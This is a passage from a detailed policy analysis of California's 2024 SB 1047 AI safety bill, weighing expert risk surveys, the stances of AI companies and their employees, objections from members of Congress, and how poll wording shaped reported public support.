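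Researchers who ignored the survey invitation might differ from those who replied. But even if all of them believed the risk of extinction was zero, more than a thousand published AI researchers would still have put it at 5 percent or higher. That is enough to refute the idea that only outsiders and activists took extinction seriously, and a legislator needed no more than that from the survey.

The exact figure is less reliable. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in percentages gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100, while people asked to answer in the form "1 in X" gave a median about 750,000 times lower. AI researchers would not necessarily be as erratic, but Grace herself calls the estimates rough and recommends closer study rather than acting on the precise numbers.

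Later surveys show no sign that the worry has faded. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024, and its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summed up their view of advanced AI in its full title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought." A rival survey by O'Donovan and colleagues in 2025 was about 50 percent larger than Grace's 2023 survey, but only 4 percent of the people invited responded.

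*Why do Experts Disagree* found that many AI experts knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew the least were the least worried. The paper treats this lack of knowledge as an influence on how people judge the risk, but worry might also lead people to read more about safety. Grace found no such difference in the median of a much larger sample, though she had asked how much people had thought about the subject, not what they knew.

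*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts from several countries in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The panel put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10 percent for 18 of 24 types of risk if developers and governments carried on as usual. With practical countermeasures, it still put the chance above 10 percent for five types, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks.

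These percentages are not comparable with Grace's, because the panel's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. The $100 billion is still 200 times the $500 million in SB 1047. The Delphi method also encourages members to bring their answers closer together, so their final agreement is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who had never compared answers.

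Surveying the same panel repeatedly may eventually be a more useful way to judge experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports new answers from a standing panel to a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, which the panel first answered in the summer of 2025. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of prediction. Its members also forecast near-term results on AI tests, so they will build the kind of track record that nobody had in 2024.

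### From a serious risk to a particular bill

None of this shows whether SB 1047 was a good response. Grace and her colleagues asked their questions before the bill existed, and the Delphi panel rated risks rather than laws. To support the bill, a legislator who thought the risk was serious also had to believe that the danger would come from models above the bill's thresholds, that tests could reveal it in time, that legal duties would change what companies did, and that the benefits would justify the burden. A legislator who put the risk at 10 percent could reasonably vote no because the tests seemed worthless, while one who put it at 1 percent could vote yes because published safety protocols and whistleblower protections seemed to impose little burden.

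Some of the scientists later agreed on other proposals. Li had ended her essay by offering to work with Wiener on a different law, and after the veto Newsom chose her to help design new rules (Fortune, 2024). In 2025 Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Lessig signed a letter supporting SB 813, a California bill to set up voluntary testing of AI systems. The nonprofit Fathom, which co-sponsored the bill, published the letter. Milder proposals that year also won over some opponents of SB 1047, according to the California State Senate's *Voluntary AI rules are getting critics to yes*.

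The four professors' support for SB 813 is in some tension with their earlier letter. In 2024 they called a set of compulsory duties the bare minimum for effective regulation, but a year later they joined in calling a voluntary scheme the best-designed model yet. They may have settled for what could pass after the veto, or seen the scheme as an addition to compulsory rules. Either way, calling the duties the "bare minimum" was a political judgement, and their scientific standing gave it no extra weight.

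## The split among AI companies and their employees

Most of the scientists who argued publicly over SB 1047 could only guess at what AI companies had built but not yet released, while some of the companies' own staff knew. In August and September 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies gave Newsom or the Legislature their views on the bill. They disagreed about the bill but almost entirely agreed that the danger from AI was real.

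### OpenAI's case for a federal law

OpenAI (2024) came out against the bill on 21 August in a letter to Wiener from Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer. The bill's last Assembly committee had amended it six days earlier. Kwon wrote that OpenAI shared the aim of making frontier models safe, but his main objection was that the federal government should do the job. He argued that chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are matters of national security, and that the experts on them work in places like the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the new US AI Safety Institute. He said states that hired their own experts would compete with those agencies for scarce people. He also warned that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation, and that engineers and founders would leave California.

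The point about weapons is partly right, since a state attorney general's office knows little about pathogens. But under the bill, developers would have run the tests themselves, and California would have needed expertise mainly to judge whether their precautions were reasonable. Kwon's comparison of AI with the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government mostly regulates, supports his argument less well, because California had passed internet laws on consumer privacy and net neutrality when Congress did not.

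Wiener answered the same day, in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), that Kwon's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision" of the bill. This was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned the Attorney General's powers and the Board of Frontier Models but objected to any state having such a role and did not dispute the details. He didn't call the tests impractical or the safety protocols a bad idea. Wiener also pointed to support from Jack Shanahan, a retired general and former head of the Pentagon's AI center, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense. Their support shows that at least some people with a background in national security thought a state could legislate on the subject.

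The strength of Kwon's argument depended on how likely a federal law was. He named three bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed, which would have given the AI Safety Institute legal backing, widened researchers' access to computing, and supported AI education. As he described them, none would have required a developer to test a model before releasing it. Anthropic wrote to Newsom on the same day and agreed that, in theory, the federal government might handle these risks best. But it expected Congress not to act in time, so it came to a different view of the state bill.

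### The reply from two former employees

On 22 August, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both resigned from OpenAI, reminded California's leaders that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for government intervention in 2023. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they wrote that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They also quoted an earlier promise by Altman, taken from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, to "aggressively support all regulation".

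The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it sounds, because Altman had asked for federal rules and Kwon was still asking for them. Only the promise about "all regulation" conflicts with opposing a state bill.

Saunders and Kokotajlo had a better argument about OpenAI's voluntary commitments, which Kwon had presented as part of the federal approach. Like Bengio, they noted that these commitments already covered much of what SB 1047 required, and they said OpenAI's opposition to the bill raised doubts about how serious it was about keeping them. A company can sincerely intend to keep a promise and still not want a court to decide whether it has, but Kwon had not made that objection to enforcement.

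Saunders and Kokotajlo also gave reasons to distrust promises that nobody enforces. They wrote that OpenAI had released GPT-4 in India against its own safety procedures and had suffered a major security breach while claiming to have strict controls. It had also told departing employees to give up the right to criticise it or lose shares worth millions of dollars. OpenAI had reversed that last practice by September, according to *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. Saunders and Kokotajlo acknowledged that none of these incidents had caused a catastrophe. The press had already reported most of them, so legislators did not have to rely entirely on the word of two people who had left unhappy. OpenAI replied that the pair had misrepresented its position on the bill, according to *Disappointed but not surprised*,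 a repost of a TechCrunch report.

The two men responded to the fear that companies would leave California by recalling that OpenAI had made a similar warning about the European Union's AI Act and had then stayed. Goldman recommends checking this kind of track record, but it was incomplete in August 2024 because the Act had only just come into force and its main duties did not yet apply.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

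On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support the bill as written but would if lawmakers made all the changes it proposed. If they made only some of the changes, it "may or may not" support the bill.

Anthropic accepted SB 1047's core requirement that developers of very expensive models write safety protocols and tell the truth about them. It objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to seek large penalties for an inadequate protocol before anyone had been hurt. Anthropic wanted developers to decide what their protocols contained, but to share liability if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, even if a criminal had misused the model.

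This was a bigger concession than it may look. Andreessen Horowitz and Andrew Ng wanted to hold the people who misuse a model responsible. Anthropic replied to that sort of argument with the example of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. No court would blame the laptop's maker, because the maker can't prevent the attack. But developers can train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic thought they had a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

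The final text met some of Anthropic's requests:

| Anthropic's request in July | Result in the final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but some of its powers went to the Government Operations Agency |
| Allow enforcement before harm only over a missing or ignored protocol, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophe | Partly accepted: the main penalties required harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could seek a court order over any violation |
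| Count the quality of a protocol when judging reasonable care | Accepted |
| Remove the perjury clause | Accepted |
| Remove pricing rules for cloud computing and AI models | Accepted |
| Cover a fine-tuned model only if the work cost $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater | Partly accepted: a $10 million minimum |
| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | Rejected |
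| Protect only direct employees who report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Rejected: 72 hours |
| Ask for less exact, repeatable records of tests | Rejected |

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* described the August amendments as Wiener's response to various stakeholders, including Anthropic. The amendments also moved up the start of audits, which Anthropic had not requested in its July letter. On one point, the bill may have become softer than Anthropic wanted. The company had been willing to let the state act, before any harm occurred, against a developer that lied about its protocol. Under the final text, the main penalties would have applied to such a lie only if it led to harm or an imminent threat.

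Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's view of the new version in a letter to Newsom on 21 August (Anthropic, 2024). He called it "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this". The first benefit he described was that companies would have to be honest about safety. Several had safety policies by then, but others had none or vague ones, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests. He also expected the bill to push companies to improve the science of testing.

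Amodei still worried that the Government Operations Agency's binding rules for auditors might bring back the prescriptive approach he disliked, and that the Attorney General might overuse court orders. He thought the remaining burdens would be manageable if officials were sensible. He also blamed the bill's supporters for part of the opposition, saying they had underrated the need to avoid unnecessary rules until very late.

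Amodei never wrote that Anthropic supported SB 1047, and he didn't ask Newsom to sign it. His letter also contained several possible reasons to veto the bill. Many people still summarised the letter as support. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported that the bill had Anthropic's backing, and Astral Codex Ten wrote that the company "ultimately came out in support".

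### Expert advice or a weaker bill

The case for treating Anthropic's July letter as expert advice rests on the company's experience. Its leaders had spent months writing a safety policy of the kind the bill would require, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Few people outside the industry could have known that. Those ambiguities are good evidence that nobody yet knew what an adequate protocol looked like, and that a regulator who set standards in 2024 might have set the wrong ones. Anthropic also pointed out that the bill could be read as barring outsiders from testing a model that had not already been tested. The final text fixed this by allowing use for evaluation.

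On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* argued against the company's proposals. It argued that the state's power to sue over a grossly inadequate protocol was the main way the bill could prevent a catastrophe, since some harms are hard to remedy afterwards. The author acknowledged that this power could also impose unjustified costs, agreed with several of Anthropic's smaller changes, and was unsure whether the bill was good overall. But the author would have expected different proposals from a company chiefly worried about existential risk.

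A commenter on the post used an example to explain the weakness of relying on liability. A developer worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, so it has a good reason to avoid causing it. If it contributes to a $400 billion catastrophe, it can pay only a little over 1 percent of the damage. If that catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening, society should be willing to spend up to $4 billion to remove the risk, but the developer stands to lose only $50 million on average. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives the developer far too little reason to act, and the problem gets worse as the possible disaster gets bigger. Another commenter suggested that compulsory insurance might help if insurers could price the risk properly.

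This is a strong objection to the July proposal. Anthropic's exception for imminent catastrophes answers only part of it, because the state would have to notice the danger in time. The objection applies less to the final bill, which still required reasonable care before release and let the Attorney General ask a court to enforce that duty before anyone was hurt.

Anthropic also had its own interests in the bill. It already had a safety policy, so a law that required one and left the contents to each company would demand little new work from it while forcing some competitors to catch up. Its request to narrow whistleblower protections was the hardest to explain as expert advice. Anthropic feared that employees might leak trade secrets over matters with little connection to catastrophe, and it said it did not want to limit existing protections in California's Labor Code. But the July text protected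 employees who told the Attorney General that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a company has no special expertise on whether its own staff should be free to do that. Wiener kept the protection. He also refused the longer reporting deadline, although that request did draw on Anthropic's experience of releasing models. The company thought a 72-hour deadline would distract people dealing with an incident.

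Saunders and Kokotajlo disliked some of the changes but still preferred Anthropic's conduct to OpenAI's, because Anthropic had stated specific concerns and then revised its opinion when lawmakers addressed some of them. That is a reasonable test of good faith. OpenAI's objection that regulation should be federal could not pass it, because California lawmakers could not have resolved that objection by amending a state bill.

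### Meta, Google, Microsoft and Musk

The largest companies were more clearly opposed to the bill. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, and Meta warned that the bill would make California an unfavourable place to develop and release AI. The Markup reported that Microsoft had also written to oppose the bill.

Elon Musk backed the bill, even though it would have applied to his company xAI and he had publicly insulted Wiener. He was also suing OpenAI and competing with it, so his motives may have been mixed, but SB 1047 would have put the same duties on both companies once their models passed the thresholds. Three of the biggest AI companies were trying to stop the bill, which weakens the claim by some opponents that it was a scheme by big AI companies to shut out rivals.

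### The employees' statement

On 9 September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, at least 113 current and former employees of leading AI companies (about 120, according to Axios) published a statement supporting it. They warned that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and called the bill "a meaningful step forward". The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Saunders, Kokotajlo, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, xAI's head of legal Rob Keele, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future systems before moving to Anthropic.

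The most informative signatures came from people whose employers opposed the bill. Tech.co, citing the San Francisco Standard, counted 37: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. These employees had nothing obvious to gain by signing, and they risked annoying their managers. Those who held shares in their employer may also have risked losing money.

They were a very small part of the workforce. OpenAI had more than 1,700 employees at the time, so its 15 signers were less than 1 percent. According to TIME, nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5 percent of the staff, signed another letter in 2024 objecting to military contracts. That implies DeepMind had roughly 4,000 employees, so its 19 signers were about half a percent.

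The signatures did not show that AI workers in general wanted the bill, though the other 99 percent had not declared against it either. Many were lawyers, salespeople or engineers who had never worked on dangerous capabilities, and publicly opposing an employer's position takes some courage. The letter about military contracts, which drew about ten times as many DeepMind signatures, had circulated inside the company, where signing was presumably less risky. The share of safety and testing staff who signed would be a better measure, but nobody published it.

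### How much inside knowledge was worth

Employees of AI companies had already argued in a June letter, reported by Digital Trends, that their employers held "substantial non-public information" about what their models could do and how well the safeguards worked. If so, insiders have a claim to be heard that outside professors don't. William Saunders told a US Senate subcommittee on 17 September 2024 that he had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff (*Written Testimony of William Saunders*). Kokotajlo had worked there on policy, so he was less able to judge the technology but perhaps better able to judge the company's promises.

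Legislators saw the insiders' conclusions but almost none of their evidence. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's work with experts on biological and cyber threats pointed to serious misuse in perhaps one to three years. People could check that forecast later, but he did not include test results. Employees who wanted to reveal more faced confidentiality agreements and had little legal protection. The Markup explained that existing protections mainly covered reports of violations of state law. Since no state law yet required developers to guard against critical harm, a worker who reported a dangerous model might not have been protected. The Assembly committee widened the bill's whistleblower provisions in June, shortly after the employees' letter.

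So the bill would have produced some of the evidence people needed to decide whether to pass it. This is a reason to support its reporting and whistleblower rules, even for someone who distrusted every company and every former employee. It is a much weaker reason to support the liability provisions.

Commercial interest affected the insiders' claims unevenly. When OpenAI and Anthropic said that future models could be dangerous, they were inviting regulation, but also advertising how powerful their products would be. Kwon's prediction that the bill would drive talent out of the state suited his employer and wasn't based on inside knowledge of AI. Former employees no longer had to please the companies, but some had quit in anger. The signers who still worked for companies that opposed the bill are probably the most credible about the danger. Their view of the bill itself deserves less weight,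 since most were presumably engineers and researchers with no special knowledge of liability law.

### Where the two companies stood by late 2026

Two years later, leaders at both companies were asking Washington for more than SB 1047 would have required. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, along with Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies among them, more than ten times as many as had signed in 2024. He noted that they were asking for preparations, not an immediate slowdown.

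By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had much more money at stake. Fortune (2026) reported that month that both were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, accused them that same month of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, responded that he and others there did worry about AI killing everyone. In 2024, most of the people who spoke this bluntly about OpenAI had already left the company.

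Anthropic changed its position on outside testing the most. In July 2024 it wrote that the state "should not prescribe or enforce" what went into a company's safety protocol. In November 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Amodei had left room for this change in his letter to Newsom, which said that prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. OpenAI's leaders also moved towards government involvement, but at the federal level, as Kwon had asked. Altman supported Amodei's call in September 2026 for a slowdown, which went well beyond the research support and voluntary commitments that Kwon had praised in 2024.

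## Opposition from members of Congress, and the polls each side cited

Nine California Democrats in the House of Representatives had already opposed Wiener's bill when OpenAI told him on 21 August 2024 that AI safety was a job for the federal government. Supporters responded by citing polls as evidence that the public backed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce cited a poll that seemed to show the public opposed it.

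### Why the intervention was unusual

Zoe Lofgren, who represented San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. Ro Khanna, another Silicon Valley Democrat, issued a statement six days later. He warned that the bill would punish entrepreneurs without dealing with legitimate concerns about AI, according to Opportunity Now's *Silicon Valley Reps*. On 15 August, Lofgren and Khanna joined Anna Eshoo, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa in signing a letter that asked Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House, published a statement shortly afterwards.

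Members of Congress seldom comment on bills in the California Legislature. Lofgren told Wiener that she rarely did so, and the eight called their letter "somewhat unusual", according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. They were also opposing a state senator from their own party, and they asked for the veto about two weeks before the Legislature's final votes.

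Members of Congress who thought California was wrong to act could respond more directly by passing a federal law that overrode the state's. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed this out in an open reply, *Setting the Record Straight*. As of August 2024, Congress had not passed a law on catastrophic risks from AI.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) explained their reasons in a further letter on 19 August to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the California Assembly. They had defended California's privacy laws and its special treatment under the Clean Air Act when others in Congress wanted to override them. On AI, however, they thought the federal interest was strong enough that states should defer. They mentioned competition with China and noted that only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries.

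### Hypothetical risks and untested tests

Lofgren mainly objected that the bill put hypothetical risks ahead of demonstrated ones such as discrimination and misinformation. In the letter, which House Science Committee Democrats published, she wrote that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties or created weapons. She cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues on the effects of open models. The paper found too little research to say how much these models added to the danger of cyberattacks or biological weapons beyond what people could already do. This supports Lofgren's statement that the evidence was thin, but it doesn't show whether the models were safe or dangerous.

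Wiener answered that existential risk was not the bill's focus and that other bills dealt with present harms. He also quoted Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, who objected to letting technology companies decide "the fate of our national security" without constraint. Rice's background made her opinion on who should make such decisions relevant, but her remark was not evidence about what the models could do.

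Gandhi made a much stronger claim about biological weapons than Wiener did. Wiener wrote that models were rapidly approaching a dangerous level of ability, while Gandhi wrote that they had "already provided practical assistance with acquiring biological weapons". A legislator who read both letters would have had reason to prefer Wiener's version, because he named the biologist and the reporting he relied on.

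Lofgren and Eshoo made a better argument about these weapons in their August letter to Rivas. They wanted federal rules on the physical tools, because an attacker needs materials and equipment as well as information. Such rules would work whichever model the attacker used, but they would not help against a cyberattack, which may require only a computer.

The members of Congress also thought the science of testing was too immature to support a law. According to Lofgren, the bill required companies to follow guidance that "does not yet exist" from industry and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Wiener wrote in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that NIST had just published a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models. He wanted the law to refer to such standards so that its requirements could change as the standards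 improved. He argued that legislators would never pass anything if they waited until the standards were completely clear.

Gandhi called the claim about NIST false because the bill did not make NIST's guidance compulsory and because the guidance had come out in July. Wiener had been more careful, acknowledging that the July document was only a draft. Lofgren was therefore wrong that there was nothing to refer to, but she was right that developers had no standard test to determine with confidence whether a model might cause a critical harm.

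Both supporters pointed out that the large companies had already promised to run such tests. Wiener likewise told Pelosi that "each and every one" of the large AI companies had done so. A promise to run a test doesn't show that the test works. But Lofgren's side had a similar problem, because if the tests were too poor for a state law, they were also a poor foundation for the voluntary commitments the federal government was relying on.

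### Open models, jobs and Congress

Lofgren predicted that developers would stop releasing open-weight models if the law held them responsible for other people's misuse, and that kill switches would "decimate the ecosystems" that grow up around a model. Wiener replied that, under the bill as it then stood, the duty to shut down a model ended when it left the developer's possession. He did not answer her argument about liability, which was the stronger of the two. He also did not respond to the federal report she cited, in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised against restricting open models for the time being. But the agency also wanted the government to monitor the risks, and SB 1047 would have made companies report some of the information needed to do so.

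The eight members of Congress also wrote that developers could not completely control what users did, and could not certify certain outcomes without undermining users' privacy, according to a passage quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). SB 1047 required reasonable precautions, which is much less than a promise that no customer would ever misuse a model. A company that made such a promise might have to watch its customers closely.

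Lofgren and Eshoo feared that the bill would stifle small firms' ability to compete with large ones, but they also disliked supporters' assurance that only a few large firms would have to comply, because those few might gain influence over the regulators. They suggested finding ways for small firms to meet the same requirements. That would have produced a broader law than Wiener's bill, and startups would presumably have objected.

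As evidence that companies might leave, Lofgren cited Meta's decision in July 2024 not to release an advanced model in Europe, which she blamed on European rules. This was an example of a company withholding a product from a large market, but not of one moving its offices. Wiener responded by citing California's privacy law, which had prompted similar warnings but had not driven the industry out. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor who studies Silicon Valley's economy. She expected the region to survive "reasonable regulation that carries a small burden of compliance". Saxenian had economic expertise that the computer scientists supporting the bill lacked, but her prediction was about a small burden, and opponents argued that the bill's burden would not be small.

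The last argument was that Congress should act instead. Wiener replied that, apart from a ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation "since computers used floppy disks". This was an exaggeration, since Lofgren and Eshoo had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which they credited with leading to NIST's framework for managing AI risks. But that framework was voluntary, and the two members named no pending federal bill that would have imposed SB 1047's duties. They wrote only that Congress and federal agencies were considering further rules.

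### The experts behind the letters

Lofgren and Eshoo had some claim to expertise of their own. In their letter to Rivas, they cited fifteen hearings since 2019 in which the Science Committee had made AI risks a major focus. They also had expert help that few state legislators had. They described the committee's Democratic staff as mostly scientists, engineers, lawyers and policy specialists, who had written a memo on the latest amendments.

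The letter's sources are less impressive. It cited testimony from the linguist Emily Bender as contradicting many of the bill's assumptions, but she was one witness, and other experts had told legislators the opposite. It also said that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked a report of "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. The analysis was a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow actually improve gradually, and only look sudden because of how researchers score them. Models could still have these abilities, and gradual improvement would, if anything, make dangerous ones easier to predict and tests more useful.

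In the statement quoted by The Voice of San Francisco, Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and referred readers to one expert, Fei-Fei Li, whom she described as California's top AI academic. She did not mention Hinton, Bengio or Russell, who were at least as eminent and had written to Newsom in favour of the bill. Russell also worked in California.

Many of the objections from the nine members of Congress had the same source. Lofgren wrote on 7 August that the bill "could have a pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness in AI, especially in California". The letter from the eight a week later contained the same words, with "and governance" added. Pelosi's statement noted that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had concerns, as TechCrunch's *Nancy Pelosi criticizes California AI bill as 'ill-informed'* reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce then cited Lofgren's letter and Khanna's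 statement in a letter to Newsom. By Goldman's reasoning, the later members' objections added little evidence to Lofgren's.

The eight members of Congress wrote to Newsom on the same day that an Assembly committee amended the bill. Four days later, Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged that the changes were substantial. They liked the new public reporting requirements, the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, but still thought the bill should fail.

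State legislators had been hearing most of these arguments for months. Lofgren wrote that she had not expected the bill to move quickly. Wiener called this puzzling, because he had published an outline almost a year before and the bill had been through four policy committees, a fiscal committee and a vote of the full Senate. The Legislature passed it by wide margins two weeks after the eight members of Congress sent their letter.

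Supporters also looked for other motives. In The American Prospect, Garrison Lovely added up the career donations to three of the bill's House opponents from their top 20 contributors. He found more than $2.7 million from leading AI companies and investors, and another $1.5 million from software companies in trade groups that opposed the bill. Google and its employees accounted for nearly $1 million, and Lofgren's daughter worked on Google's legal team. Any member from Silicon Valley would be expected to receive some of these donations, since many constituents work for such companies. The totals also cover whole careers, much of which preceded the debate over AI. The donations justify some caution about what these members said on the industry's behalf, but they don't explain why Lofgren misread a paper.

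Wiener was likely to run for Pelosi's seat once she left Congress, and Politico reported speculation that she opposed his bill to protect her daughter, a possible rival for the seat. Pelosi said on the radio that her objection had "nothing to do with elections", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*. She endorsed Wiener's opponent in 2026, but that does not establish why she opposed his bill two years earlier.

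### What the members of Congress did next

Lofgren welcomed the veto on the day Newsom announced it. She repeated in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that the issue belonged at the federal level, and said that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". After the veto, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked her and her colleagues to pass national versions of the provisions they had praised, starting with whistleblower protections (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

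The debate in Washington then turned to blocking state AI laws, and in 2025 House Republicans passed a ten-year moratorium on them. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who had not signed the 2024 letter, led colleagues from the state in asking the Senate to reject it, according to the Office of Rep. Matsui. In November Matsui (2025) opposed a draft executive order that would have withheld federal money from states with AI laws the administration considered onerous. A person could consistently have opposed SB 1047 and supported these letters, because wanting states to defer to a federal law doesn't require accepting a federal ban that puts nothing in place of state rules.

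In 2026, Khanna proposed a federal AI regulator, consistent with the view that Washington should regulate AI. The proposal was more ambitious than anything left in SB 1047 when he urged Newsom to veto it, because Wiener had just dropped the bill's planned regulator to satisfy its critics.

### Eight polls on one bill

Gandhi told the nine members that their opposition was in "stark contrast" to what their constituents wanted, and cited a poll in which 77 percent of California voters supported the bill. At least eight polls asked about SB 1047 or a description of it. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that wants politicians to regulate AI and slow it down, ran three alone and a fourth with Dean Ball, an early critic of the bill. The Center for AI Safety, Economic Security Project Action (which described itself as a co-sponsor of the bill) and the California Chamber of Commerce each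 paid for one. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) and two state universities included a question in a wider election poll.

| Sponsor and date (2024) | People asked | What the question told them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, through David Binder Research, before August | California voters | Companies must test for catastrophic risks and add safeguards | 77% support |
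| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | Tests and liability, then arguments from both sides | 59% support, 20% oppose |
| AIPI, 4–5 August | 1,000 California voters | The bill before the August amendments | 65% support, 25% oppose |
| California Chamber of Commerce, through Bold Decision, 9–12 August | 1,005 likely California voters | A new agency, fines for small startups and lost jobs | 28% support, 46% oppose |
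| AIPI, late August | Californians | Tests, and liability for developers who took no appropriate precautions | About 70% support |
| Economic Security Project Action, through YouGov, 11–13 September | 1,136 registered voters across the United States | Almost the same as the Binder question | 78% support |
| AIPI with Dean Ball, 13–14 September | 1,018 likely California voters | The bill's main provisions, then arguments from both sides | 62% support, 25% oppose |
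| USC and two state universities, 12–25 September | 1,685 likely California voters | Safety measures for developers of advanced models | 57% support, 15% oppose |

AIPI's second poll and the Chamber's are comparable because both were online surveys of about a thousand Californians, conducted within a nine-day period. Supporters led by 40 points in AIPI's poll and trailed by 18 in the Chamber's. Public opinion does not change that much in a week over a bill most people have barely heard of, so the difference must come mainly from the questions.

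### Phrases that pushed the answer

To his credit, the Chamber's pollster published the full questionnaire. In *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024), respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs in five years. They then read that SB 1047 would create an agency "to determine how AI models can be developed", that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars" if they did not carry out "orders from state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave the state. Finally, the question asked for an opinion, "given everything you just read".

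Respondents read a description that left out the bill's focus on safety. The phrase about startups was also badly misleading. Under the final bill, a company could owe $20 million for a first violation only if it had spent $200 million on computing power to train the model. The July text did include the agency, but to oversee compliance with safety rules, and developers did not need its permission to train a model. Perhaps more surprisingly, 28 percent of respondents still supported the bill and 26 percent were neutral.

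The polls that the bill's sponsors paid for used wording that favored the bill. YouGov's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024) told people that companies would have to test powerful AI systems before release and add reasonable safeguards to any that could do catastrophic harm, such as financial disruption, a power blackout or biological weapons. It added that the Attorney General could hold companies accountable if they failed to do so. This was a much more accurate account of the bill than the Chamber's, but it gave three frightening examples and no costs, and left out the audits, the paperwork and the dispute over open models. Few people will say that a company should be free to release, without reasonable safeguards, a system that can make biological weapons.

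David Binder Research had used almost the same wording in its poll for the Center for AI Safety. *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024), from the sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, presented the two results as confirming each other. Their agreement shows only that similar wording produced similar answers. YouGov also polled voters nationwide, most of whom Newsom did not represent. The 80 percent in the headline was the share who wanted him to sign the bill, while 78 percent said they supported it.

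AIPI's July question was more balanced. It gave the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons, then the opponents' warnings about red tape, small developers and companies leaving. AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) then asked the same people about separate parts of the bill, and their answers show the effect of wording within a single sample. Some 74 percent supported safety measures described by their benefit, "to prevent hazardous capabilities and risks to public safety". Only 53 percent supported a new office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee compliance, though it would have helped to enforce those measures.

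The answer choices also affected the results. When AIPI asked how legislators should vote, 47 percent said for the bill, 15 percent said against, and 38 percent were not sure. When it asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, with no option for the unsure, 60 percent chose "just right". Since so many had been unsure a few questions earlier, many of those people can't have had a settled view of the bill.

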